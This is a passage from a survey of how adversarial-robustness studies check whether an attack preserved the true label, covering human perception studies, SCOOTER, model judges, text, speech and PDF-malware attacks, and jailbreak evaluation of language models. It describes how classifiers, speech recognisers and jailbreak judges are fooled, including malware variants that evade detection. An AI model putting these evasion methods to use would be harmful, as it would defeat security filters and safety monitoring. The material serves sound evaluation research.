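Two studies from 2023 bear more directly on whether labels stay fixed. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a named class, such as a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards that class more often than would be expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

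This is a change in preference, not in label, since someone who finds one picture of a vase slightly more cat-like than another will still call both vases. But it does show that human responses shift gradually within the radii used in robustness tests. The shift is too small to change the label people give most images, but it might change the label of an image they already disagree about.

In the same year, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found much larger effects using small perturbations computed from adversarially trained networks. These often changed the category people reported, and could steer them towards one the researchers had chosen. When the perturbations were computed from ordinary networks, with the same limit on size, people went on reporting the original categories. The images that Bartoldson and colleagues relabelled fit this pattern, since they came from attacks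 on an adversarially trained network and included horses that people took for dogs.

Whether people keep their answer therefore depends on the direction of a perturbation as well as its size, and attacks on robust networks often find the directions that matter to people. A researcher who tests a radius on people with random noise, or with attacks on an ordinary network, may find that they keep every label, even though attacks on a robust network within the same radius would change some of their answers.

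How to score such an image depends on what we take the oracle to be. If most unhurried people now see a dog, then under the compromise definition the label has changed, and a model that answers "dog" is right. If the photographed animal decides the label, both the people and the model were fooled, and a human panel can't check the attack because it shares the model's mistake. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that people's labels will stay the same.

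### Attacks without a distance limit

Human judgement is needed more when an attack has no distance limit. Gilmer and colleagues argue that such attacks are closer to what real attackers do. They sort attackers by what each must preserve, and each constraint requires asking people a different question.

- An indistinguishable perturbation must pass a same-or-different test against the original.
- A content-preserving perturbation must still show the same particular thing, such as the same person.
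- A non-suspicious input must look real, but there is no original for comparison.
- A content-constrained input must show some member of a class, such as any cat.
- An unconstrained input needs no check by a person, because the attacker may submit anything.

Only the first of these requires a change that people can't see, and Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case of it. They also distinguish people's roles. The viewers of the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side. When someone tries to get compromising images of a victim past an automatic filter, the people who see them are neutral, but the victim must be clearly recognisable. A guard who checks visitors for disguises is an opponent. A panel told to look for alterations models the guard well but not the boxing viewers.

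In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that replaces the distance limit with a rule about content. Defenders submit a classifier that tells birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any image that is unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, and they win if the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. Excluding images that people would argue about makes human labels much more dependable, but it also leaves borderline cases untested.

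Generative attacks also depend on human judgement. Some produce an image from scratch, so there is no original label to copy, and someone has to confirm that the image shows the intended class. Others alter a photograph's latent representation, a compressed list of numbers that a generator converts back into an image. A small change to those numbers can redraw the background or move the edges of an object, so a small distance between latent representations does not imply a small distance in pixels.

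Checks on attacks of this kind are often modest. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how often 36 models failed on ImageNet photographs under six kinds of alteration, one of which overlaid semi-transparent geometric patterns. To check the patterns, six people labelled 25 patterned or plain images at each of four levels of opacity, choosing among ten classes without a time limit. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level, good evidence that this pattern leaves the objects recognisable. However, the ten classes were visually distinct, and the check covered only one configuration of one kind of alteration.

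### SCOOTER

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out to make such checks more rigorous for attacks that claim to look unaltered. They start with a definition in which people appear in every condition. Let P(y | x) be the share of people who would give image x the label y, and let R(x) be a person's rating of how real x looks. For an original x that the model classifies correctly, an altered image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if:

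1. the most common human label is the same for x and x′
2. the model's answer on x′ differs from that label
3. the average of R(x′) is within a tolerance Δ of the average of R(x) for original images

The first condition is lenient, because the label still counts as preserved if the share of people who say "cat" falls from 95% to 51%. The third condition adds a requirement that boxing fans would not impose, since it excludes every visibly altered image whose content is intact.

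The study tests the third condition. Participants went through these steps online:

1. They passed a colour-vision test with five images.
2. They read instructions about common alterations, then picked out the altered image in at least five of six pairs.
3. They rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without seeing the originals for comparison.
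4. They also rated six control images, three of them obviously altered and three containing an instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

In the first experiment, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people and kept 74 after screening. Seventeen failed the colour test, although everyone had reported normal colour vision. Some of the seventeen were probably inattentive, because many of them never chose "I don't see a digit".

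Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test rather than an ordinary significance test, because failing to find a difference between two averages doesn't show that they are equal. The equivalence test checks whether the data are strong enough to rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points. The researchers chose 0.2 because the average rating of real photographs varied by about that much when they repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their data.

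They tested six attacks with 346 participants in total, and a seventh with 50 sets of ratings collected later. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of 4/255. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion image generators. The seventh, GA-DMI-FSA, is designed to transfer between models.

| Attack | Participants | Fooled the classifier | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Gap |
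|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 50 | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

None of the seven attacks passed. The smallest gap was five times the tolerance, and the two attacks with the smallest gaps were also the least successful against the classifier. These are averages for whole attacks, so they don't give the share of individual images that people accepted, and an attack that fails on average may still produce some images that nobody would question.

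The test also made alterations easier to notice than they would be for someone scrolling through photographs, because participants had just learned what alterations look like, half of the pictures were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The classifier's robust training probably forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary network would have required. Both factors make the result weaker evidence about attacks in everyday use, although gaps of more than 1 point are unlikely to disappear entirely where alterations are harder to notice.

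Ratings of real images also varied between experiments. They averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four experiments but only 0.49 to 0.72 in the three with AdvPP, ACA and GA-DMI-FSA, even though the real images in every experiment came from the same collection. Participants evidently became more suspicious of real images when the altered ones were harder to spot, so people's judgement of even a real image depends on what other images they see.

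SCOOTER did not ask people what the images showed, so the first condition of the definition remains untested. This matters most for ACA, which produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, according to Fazlija and colleagues. NCF had the least convincing images, with garish colours over large areas, but it fooled the classifier 92% of the time. If the objects remain recognisable, as they usually do after recolouring, NCF would be the most useful attack for somebody who only has to preserve content.

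### A person inside the search

A panel normally sees the images after the attack has finished. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, let people guide the search itself. They used an evolutionary method that needs only the classifier's label for each image, not its gradients or scores:

1. The program generates a population of altered candidates, at most 20 at a time.
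2. A person selects the few that look closest to the original.
3. The program shifts its search towards images like the selected ones and generates a new population.
4. The process repeats until it reaches an altered image that the classifier labels differently.

People are better at choosing between images than at rating similarity with a number, and this method only requires choices. It also assumes that each person's choices form a consistent ranking, so that someone who finds A closer than B and B closer than C also finds A closer than C. Each search in the experiments required asking a person about ten questions. Salamati and colleagues found adversarial examples for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, including some against networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. Different people made similar selections, which sometimes differed from a ranking by L1 distance.

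The method replaces the pixel norm with direct human judgement, but people judge similarity rather than the label. A person who has to choose the closest of 20 candidates will choose one even if all of them have lost their content. Adding the option "none of these still shows the original class" would turn the procedure into a check on the label with little extra work.

### Multimodal models as judges

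Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a full human study at about £215 per attack. They estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, could rate all 2,966 altered images for about $4.90. They adapted the participants' instructions for the model and had it rate each image separately on the same scale.

| Images | Average human rating | Average GPT-4o rating | Classified correctly by GPT-4o |
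|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | +0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o also rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. For the four attacks with the most obvious changes, it would have led a researcher to the right conclusion at a tiny fraction of the price. But it would have accepted about 170 of the 241 successful AdvPP images as real, although people on average leaned towards calling them modified. GPT-4o was least reliable on the attack that people also found hardest, which is where a researcher would most want a second opinion.

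Conventional image-quality scores did worse. Of 15 scores that compare an image with its original, TOPIQ, which is computed by a neural network, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv but below 0.3 for every other attack. SSIM's correlation for SemAdv was only 0.07.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models would do. They also concern detecting signs of alteration, which is a different task from labelling. Bartoldson and colleagues did use GPT-4 for labelling, but only alongside three people. Zimmerli and colleagues' results suggest caution about automatic labelling too. Models trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, are natural candidates for the task, yet the six kinds of alteration changed 27.9% of their correct answers on average, even though nobody had designed those alterations against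 a particular model.

A deliberate attack on the judge would be worse. Let f be the classifier under test, J the judge and y the original label, and suppose that the attacker searches for an x′ with f(x′) ≠ y and J(x′) = y. In some of the images this search finds, the content has survived and f is wrong. In others, the content has changed, J has missed the change, and f may be right. Both kinds of image meet the attacker's conditions, so the test would record a failure even when f is right. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it, and including a judge in an attack's objective is a clear instance.

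Keeping the judge secret helps only partly. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations fooled two networks that were not used to make them, one of them adversarially trained. A human panel can be fooled too, since Gaziv and his co-authors shifted people's answers with perturbations computed entirely from networks. Still, an attacker can adjust an image far more easily against a model than against a human panel, because the model answers instantly and can be queried millions of times.

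A judge that labelled every possible image correctly would be the perfect classifier that researchers lack. A judge that is better than the classifier but too slow or expensive to deploy could still be useful, as long as people audit it. For example, suppose a model reviews 1,000 attacked images and decides that 700 have kept their label and 300 have not. People then label a random 50 from each group and find that 5 of the first 50 and 40 of the second 50 have lost their label, which makes them invalid. The estimated number of invalid images is 700 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.8 = 310. If an attack has fooled the judge, the first sample will contain more invalid images and the estimate will rise. The estimate remains unbiased however bad the judge is, although a worse judge increases the number of human labels needed for a precise answer.

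## What replaces the oracle in text, sound and software?

Small changes to an image can be invisible, but a reader can usually see even one changed character in a sentence. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, add that text has no standard distance comparable to the p-norms. Researchers who attack text classifiers or translation programs therefore need another reason to believe that the correct answer hasn't changed. They usually argue that the altered text has kept its meaning, which is hard for a program to check.

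### Three ways to limit a change to text

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, counted in characters or words. Changing "the drug is now safe" to "the drug is not safe" takes one character and reverses the meaning. "The medicine is currently safe" keeps the meaning but takes many more edits. Edit distance can therefore be small when the meaning changes and large when it doesn't, and pixel norms have the same problem with images. It works best for misspellings, which readers can mentally correct.

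In word substitution, the attacker may only replace words with similar ones. A program measures similarity by comparing the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which each word occurs. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their vector lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this is 24/25 = 0.96. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close together. Some attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart.

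A sentence encoder produces one embedding for a whole sentence, and an attack can require the embeddings of the original and altered sentences to have a high cosine similarity. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) cites correlations of 0.78 and 0.87 between the scores of two such encoders and human ratings on a standard benchmark. Those are good results for ordinary sentence pairs, but an attack may find pairs that the encoder scores wrongly.

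Michel and colleagues show how a test can go wrong if it doesn't check whether an edit preserves meaning. Changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" replaces only one word, but the translation should change too. A test that uses the old translation as its reference would count a correct translation of the new sentence as a failure.

Real attacks produce similar cases. Morris and colleagues quote a film review in which an attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label.

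Even a perfect test of whether two texts have the same meaning would not guarantee that they have the same correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

### Did the attacks preserve meaning?

Michel and colleagues score an attack on a translation program by adding the similarity between the original and altered inputs to the relative loss in translation quality, each measured from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the sum is above 1, which means it damaged the output more than the input.

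To choose an automatic similarity score, the researchers asked people to rate 900 pairs of French sentences from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5. Of the three scores tested, chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.59. METEOR and BLEU, two common translation scores, had correlations of 0.44 and 0.42.

Ninety percent of the pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. Attacks that replaced three French words with no constraint on meaning averaged only 73 to 74, so many of them probably changed the meaning, although an average can't show how many. Attacks that swapped letters within words averaged 87 to 88, but part of that advantage may come from chrF counting shared letters. Its correlation with human ratings was only 0.38 for letter swaps alone.

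The unrestricted attacks also harmed training, as outdated labels can for images. When Michel and colleagues trained a French-to-English translation program only on altered sentences paired with the original translations, its chrF score on ordinary sentences fell from 55.7 to 53.4. When the attacks only swapped letters, the score was 55.6.

Morris and colleagues tested two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

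The wording of the question put to human judges matters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, asked two judges whether each altered sentence was similar to its original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

They then made TextFooler's limits stricter by raising the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98, and adding a grammar checker. The target was BERT, a language network they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative.

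| Reviews | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The drop of 71 to 88 points shows how strongly a model's apparent robustness depends on the limits. On Rotten Tomatoes, removing only the word-similarity limit raised the attack success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. Strict limits also reject good substitutions, so the drop doesn't measure the share of the original attacks that were invalid.

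### Nine attacks and 378 readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested directly how people label adversarial text. They showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word-based attacks. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, then said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

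| Attack | How it searches | Original label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BERTAttack | masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | evolutionary | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| FGA | evolutionary | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | evolutionary | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| PWWS | greedy | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| TextFooler | greedy | 85.9% | 61.5% |
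| Kuleshov | greedy | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| All attacks | | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered reviews | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. For BAE and CLARE, people agreed with the original label close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, while for four other attacks agreement wasn't significantly lower than for unaltered reviews.

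BAE and CLARE choose words with a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it. Both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit naturally into "the film was ___", which may explain why these two attacks often changed the text's correct label yet were among the three least suspicious.

People chose the original label for texts altered by TextFooler almost as often as they did for unaltered texts, but Morris and colleagues' raters did not generally agree that the attack preserved meaning. Both can be true because a review can lose much of its content and still be clearly negative. Checking the label may therefore be enough when testing a sentiment classifier, but not a translation program, which has to get the details right.

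The number of changed words, roughly the equivalent of L0 for images, had no measurable effect on whether people kept the original label, but changing more words made a text seem more suspicious. Limiting the number of changes may therefore make an attack harder to notice without helping to preserve the label, at least for short English reviews.

### A limit for each frequency in sound

For speech recognition, the true label is the transcription a careful listener would write. Early attacks limited changes to the sound wave by their L-infinity norm, which spreads a quiet disturbance over the whole recording. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that people could easily hear the disturbance.

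They used a limit based on masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. MP3 compression relies on the same effect to discard sounds that people wouldn't hear. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the original recording into short, overlapping windows and measure its strength at each frequency.
2. Find the loud components and calculate how far each one raises the hearing threshold around it.
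3. Combine these effects with the threshold in silence, which gives a limit θ(k) for each frequency k in that window.
4. Measure the perturbation's level p(k) on the same scale and penalise any amount above the limit.

The penalty is the average of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0) over all frequencies. Suppose the perturbation's level is 56 decibels at two frequencies. Near a loud note the threshold might be 60, so the perturbation is inaudible there and adds no penalty. At a quieter frequency the threshold might be 20, so the perturbation exceeds it by 36. The average penalty for the two is 18.

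The limit adapts to each recording, whereas an image experiment usually uses one radius for the whole test set. It also depends on an assumed volume, because Qin and colleagues set the strongest component of every recording to 96 decibels. At a higher volume, a listener might hear a disturbance that is within the limit.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) let the perturbation exceed the calculated hearing thresholds by a chosen amount. With no excess allowed, the attack worked poorly. The recogniser's word error rate, measured against the attacker's chosen sentence, was 129% for speech recordings (extra words can push it above 100%). Allowing an excess of 30 decibels, about 32 times the amplitude, lowered it to 7.5%. The reliable attacks could therefore go well beyond the thresholds, and only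 a listening test could show whether people noticed.

In their test, listeners who transcribed the altered recordings never made out the hidden sentence, and they understood the original speech as accurately as before. Qin and colleagues also ran a human study and describe their examples as effectively imperceptible, although the recogniser produced the attacker's full sentence every time.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that 25 listeners rated 82% of original recordings as clean, but only 36% of those altered within a psychoacoustic limit. In direct comparisons, the listeners judged 44% of the altered recordings identical to the original. They still transcribed the speech correctly and never identified the hidden phrase.

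Masking does not always keep listeners from noticing the perturbation, but in both studies that asked people to write down what they heard, the perturbation did not change what they wrote. This is much better evidence for the label than an audibility score alone, because the label is itself a transcription.

### Running the file

A malicious PDF causes harm through what it does on a computer, so researchers can test a changed file by opening it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, did this in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records a program's behaviour. A changed file counted as a successful evasion only if it met two conditions:

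1. The classifier labelled it harmless.
2. In the sandbox, it contacted the same internet addresses as the original malicious file.

This test needs no distance limit. One altered file grew from about 36,000 to 504,000 bytes, and its malice score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. Any sensible limit on file size would have excluded this change, but the file's malicious behaviour was the same. Xu and colleagues found variants that evaded detection and stayed malicious for all 500 original files, against both classifiers they tested.

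The sandbox also allowed more realistic changes. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier studies, including Biggio's, assumed that an attacker could only add content, because deletions might break the malware. Those studies altered the classifier's input features without producing working files. With the sandbox, Xu and colleagues could try deletions and discard any files that stopped working.

They could consult this oracle because its task was easier than the classifier's, as the sandbox only had to detect one known behaviour in a variant of one known file. Xu and colleagues point out that their study would have been unnecessary if anyone had an accurate test for every kind of malicious behaviour.

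Xu and colleagues tried a tool that takes less computation because it looks for malicious code without checking that the code runs in a real PDF reader. It accepted many variants that the changes had broken, so using it would have overstated the evasion rate.

The sandbox had four weaknesses of its own:

- **Coverage.** Of 9,688 files that appeared to contain network commands, only 1,414 showed network activity in the sandbox. Some malware may detect that it is in a sandbox, and the simulated internet was imperfect.
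- **Consistency.** Xu and colleagues ran each of the 500 files ten times. On average, a file showed its most common behaviour in 95% of runs, but the least consistent file did so in only 50%.
- **Scope.** The comparison covered network activity only. A variant could contact the right address and still fail at a later step, because the simulated internet supplied unusable downloads.
- **Cost.** Sixteen virtual machines tested about 1,000 files an hour. The experiments took roughly six days for one classifier and two for the other, mostly because of the sandbox.

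The first two weaknesses mainly cause the sandbox to reject files that still work, which makes a classifier look more robust than it is. The third has the opposite effect. Researchers can reduce these errors with repeated runs or a better simulation. Unlike a distance limit, even a flawed sandbox test still involves observing what the altered file does.

### Scoring what a language model writes

A chatbot has no fixed set of labels. In a jailbreak test, the tester tries to make a language model give a harmful answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The tester may send any prompt, so nobody has to show that the input kept its meaning. The tester must instead judge whether the output is harmful. That judgement is uncertain, and it determines the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

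People can make this judgement, but most studies use either a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model with grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares both kinds of judge with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers from HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful behaviour. Precision is the share of answers flagged by the judge that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of answers people considered harmful that the judge flagged.

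These figures determine the reported success rate:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision.

The last column applies this formula to a true rate of 30%. Gao gives a range of precision for the three chat models, so their results are ranges too.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 35% |
| Chat model with the highest recall | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.65 | 21 to 24% |
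| Chat model with the lowest recall | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.06 | about 2% |

The same answers could make a language model look 65% or 98% robust, depending on the judge. If two studies use different judges, a difference this large can easily hide the effect of a defence.

Gao recommends reporting both precision and recall, and correcting the success rate for precision. Correcting for precision alone removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. For the chat model with the lowest recall, this would lower a rate that is already far too low. The true rate is the reported rate multiplied by precision and divided by recall.

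Even the full correction works only if precision and recall stay the same, and precision changes with the share of harmful answers. Suppose half the answers in the validation set were harmful. Given its precision and recall, the trained classifier would then flag about 19% of harmless answers. If a well-defended model gave harmful answers only 5% of the time, the classifier would flag nearly all of those and 19% of the rest, so the reported rate would be about 23% rather than 5%.

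*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) explains that attacks may also produce distorted answers unlike those used to train judges. On a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many judges performed close to random guessing, and results varied widely depending on which model had written the answers.

A judge that performs at chance on such a dataset flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. If it flags 40% of each, the measured success rate is 40% whether the true rate is 5% or 80%, so its scores contain no information about robustness.

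*A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear correlation with human ratings even after averaging several judges' scores, which suggests that the judges make some of the same mistakes. Gao also attacked the judges directly and concluded that many success rates from chat-model judges are unreliable, both on average and when the judges are deliberately attacked. A sample of human labels can reveal these errors, but the labelled answers have to come from the same attacks and language model as the reported score, because a judge that does well on one model's answers may do no better than chance on another's.
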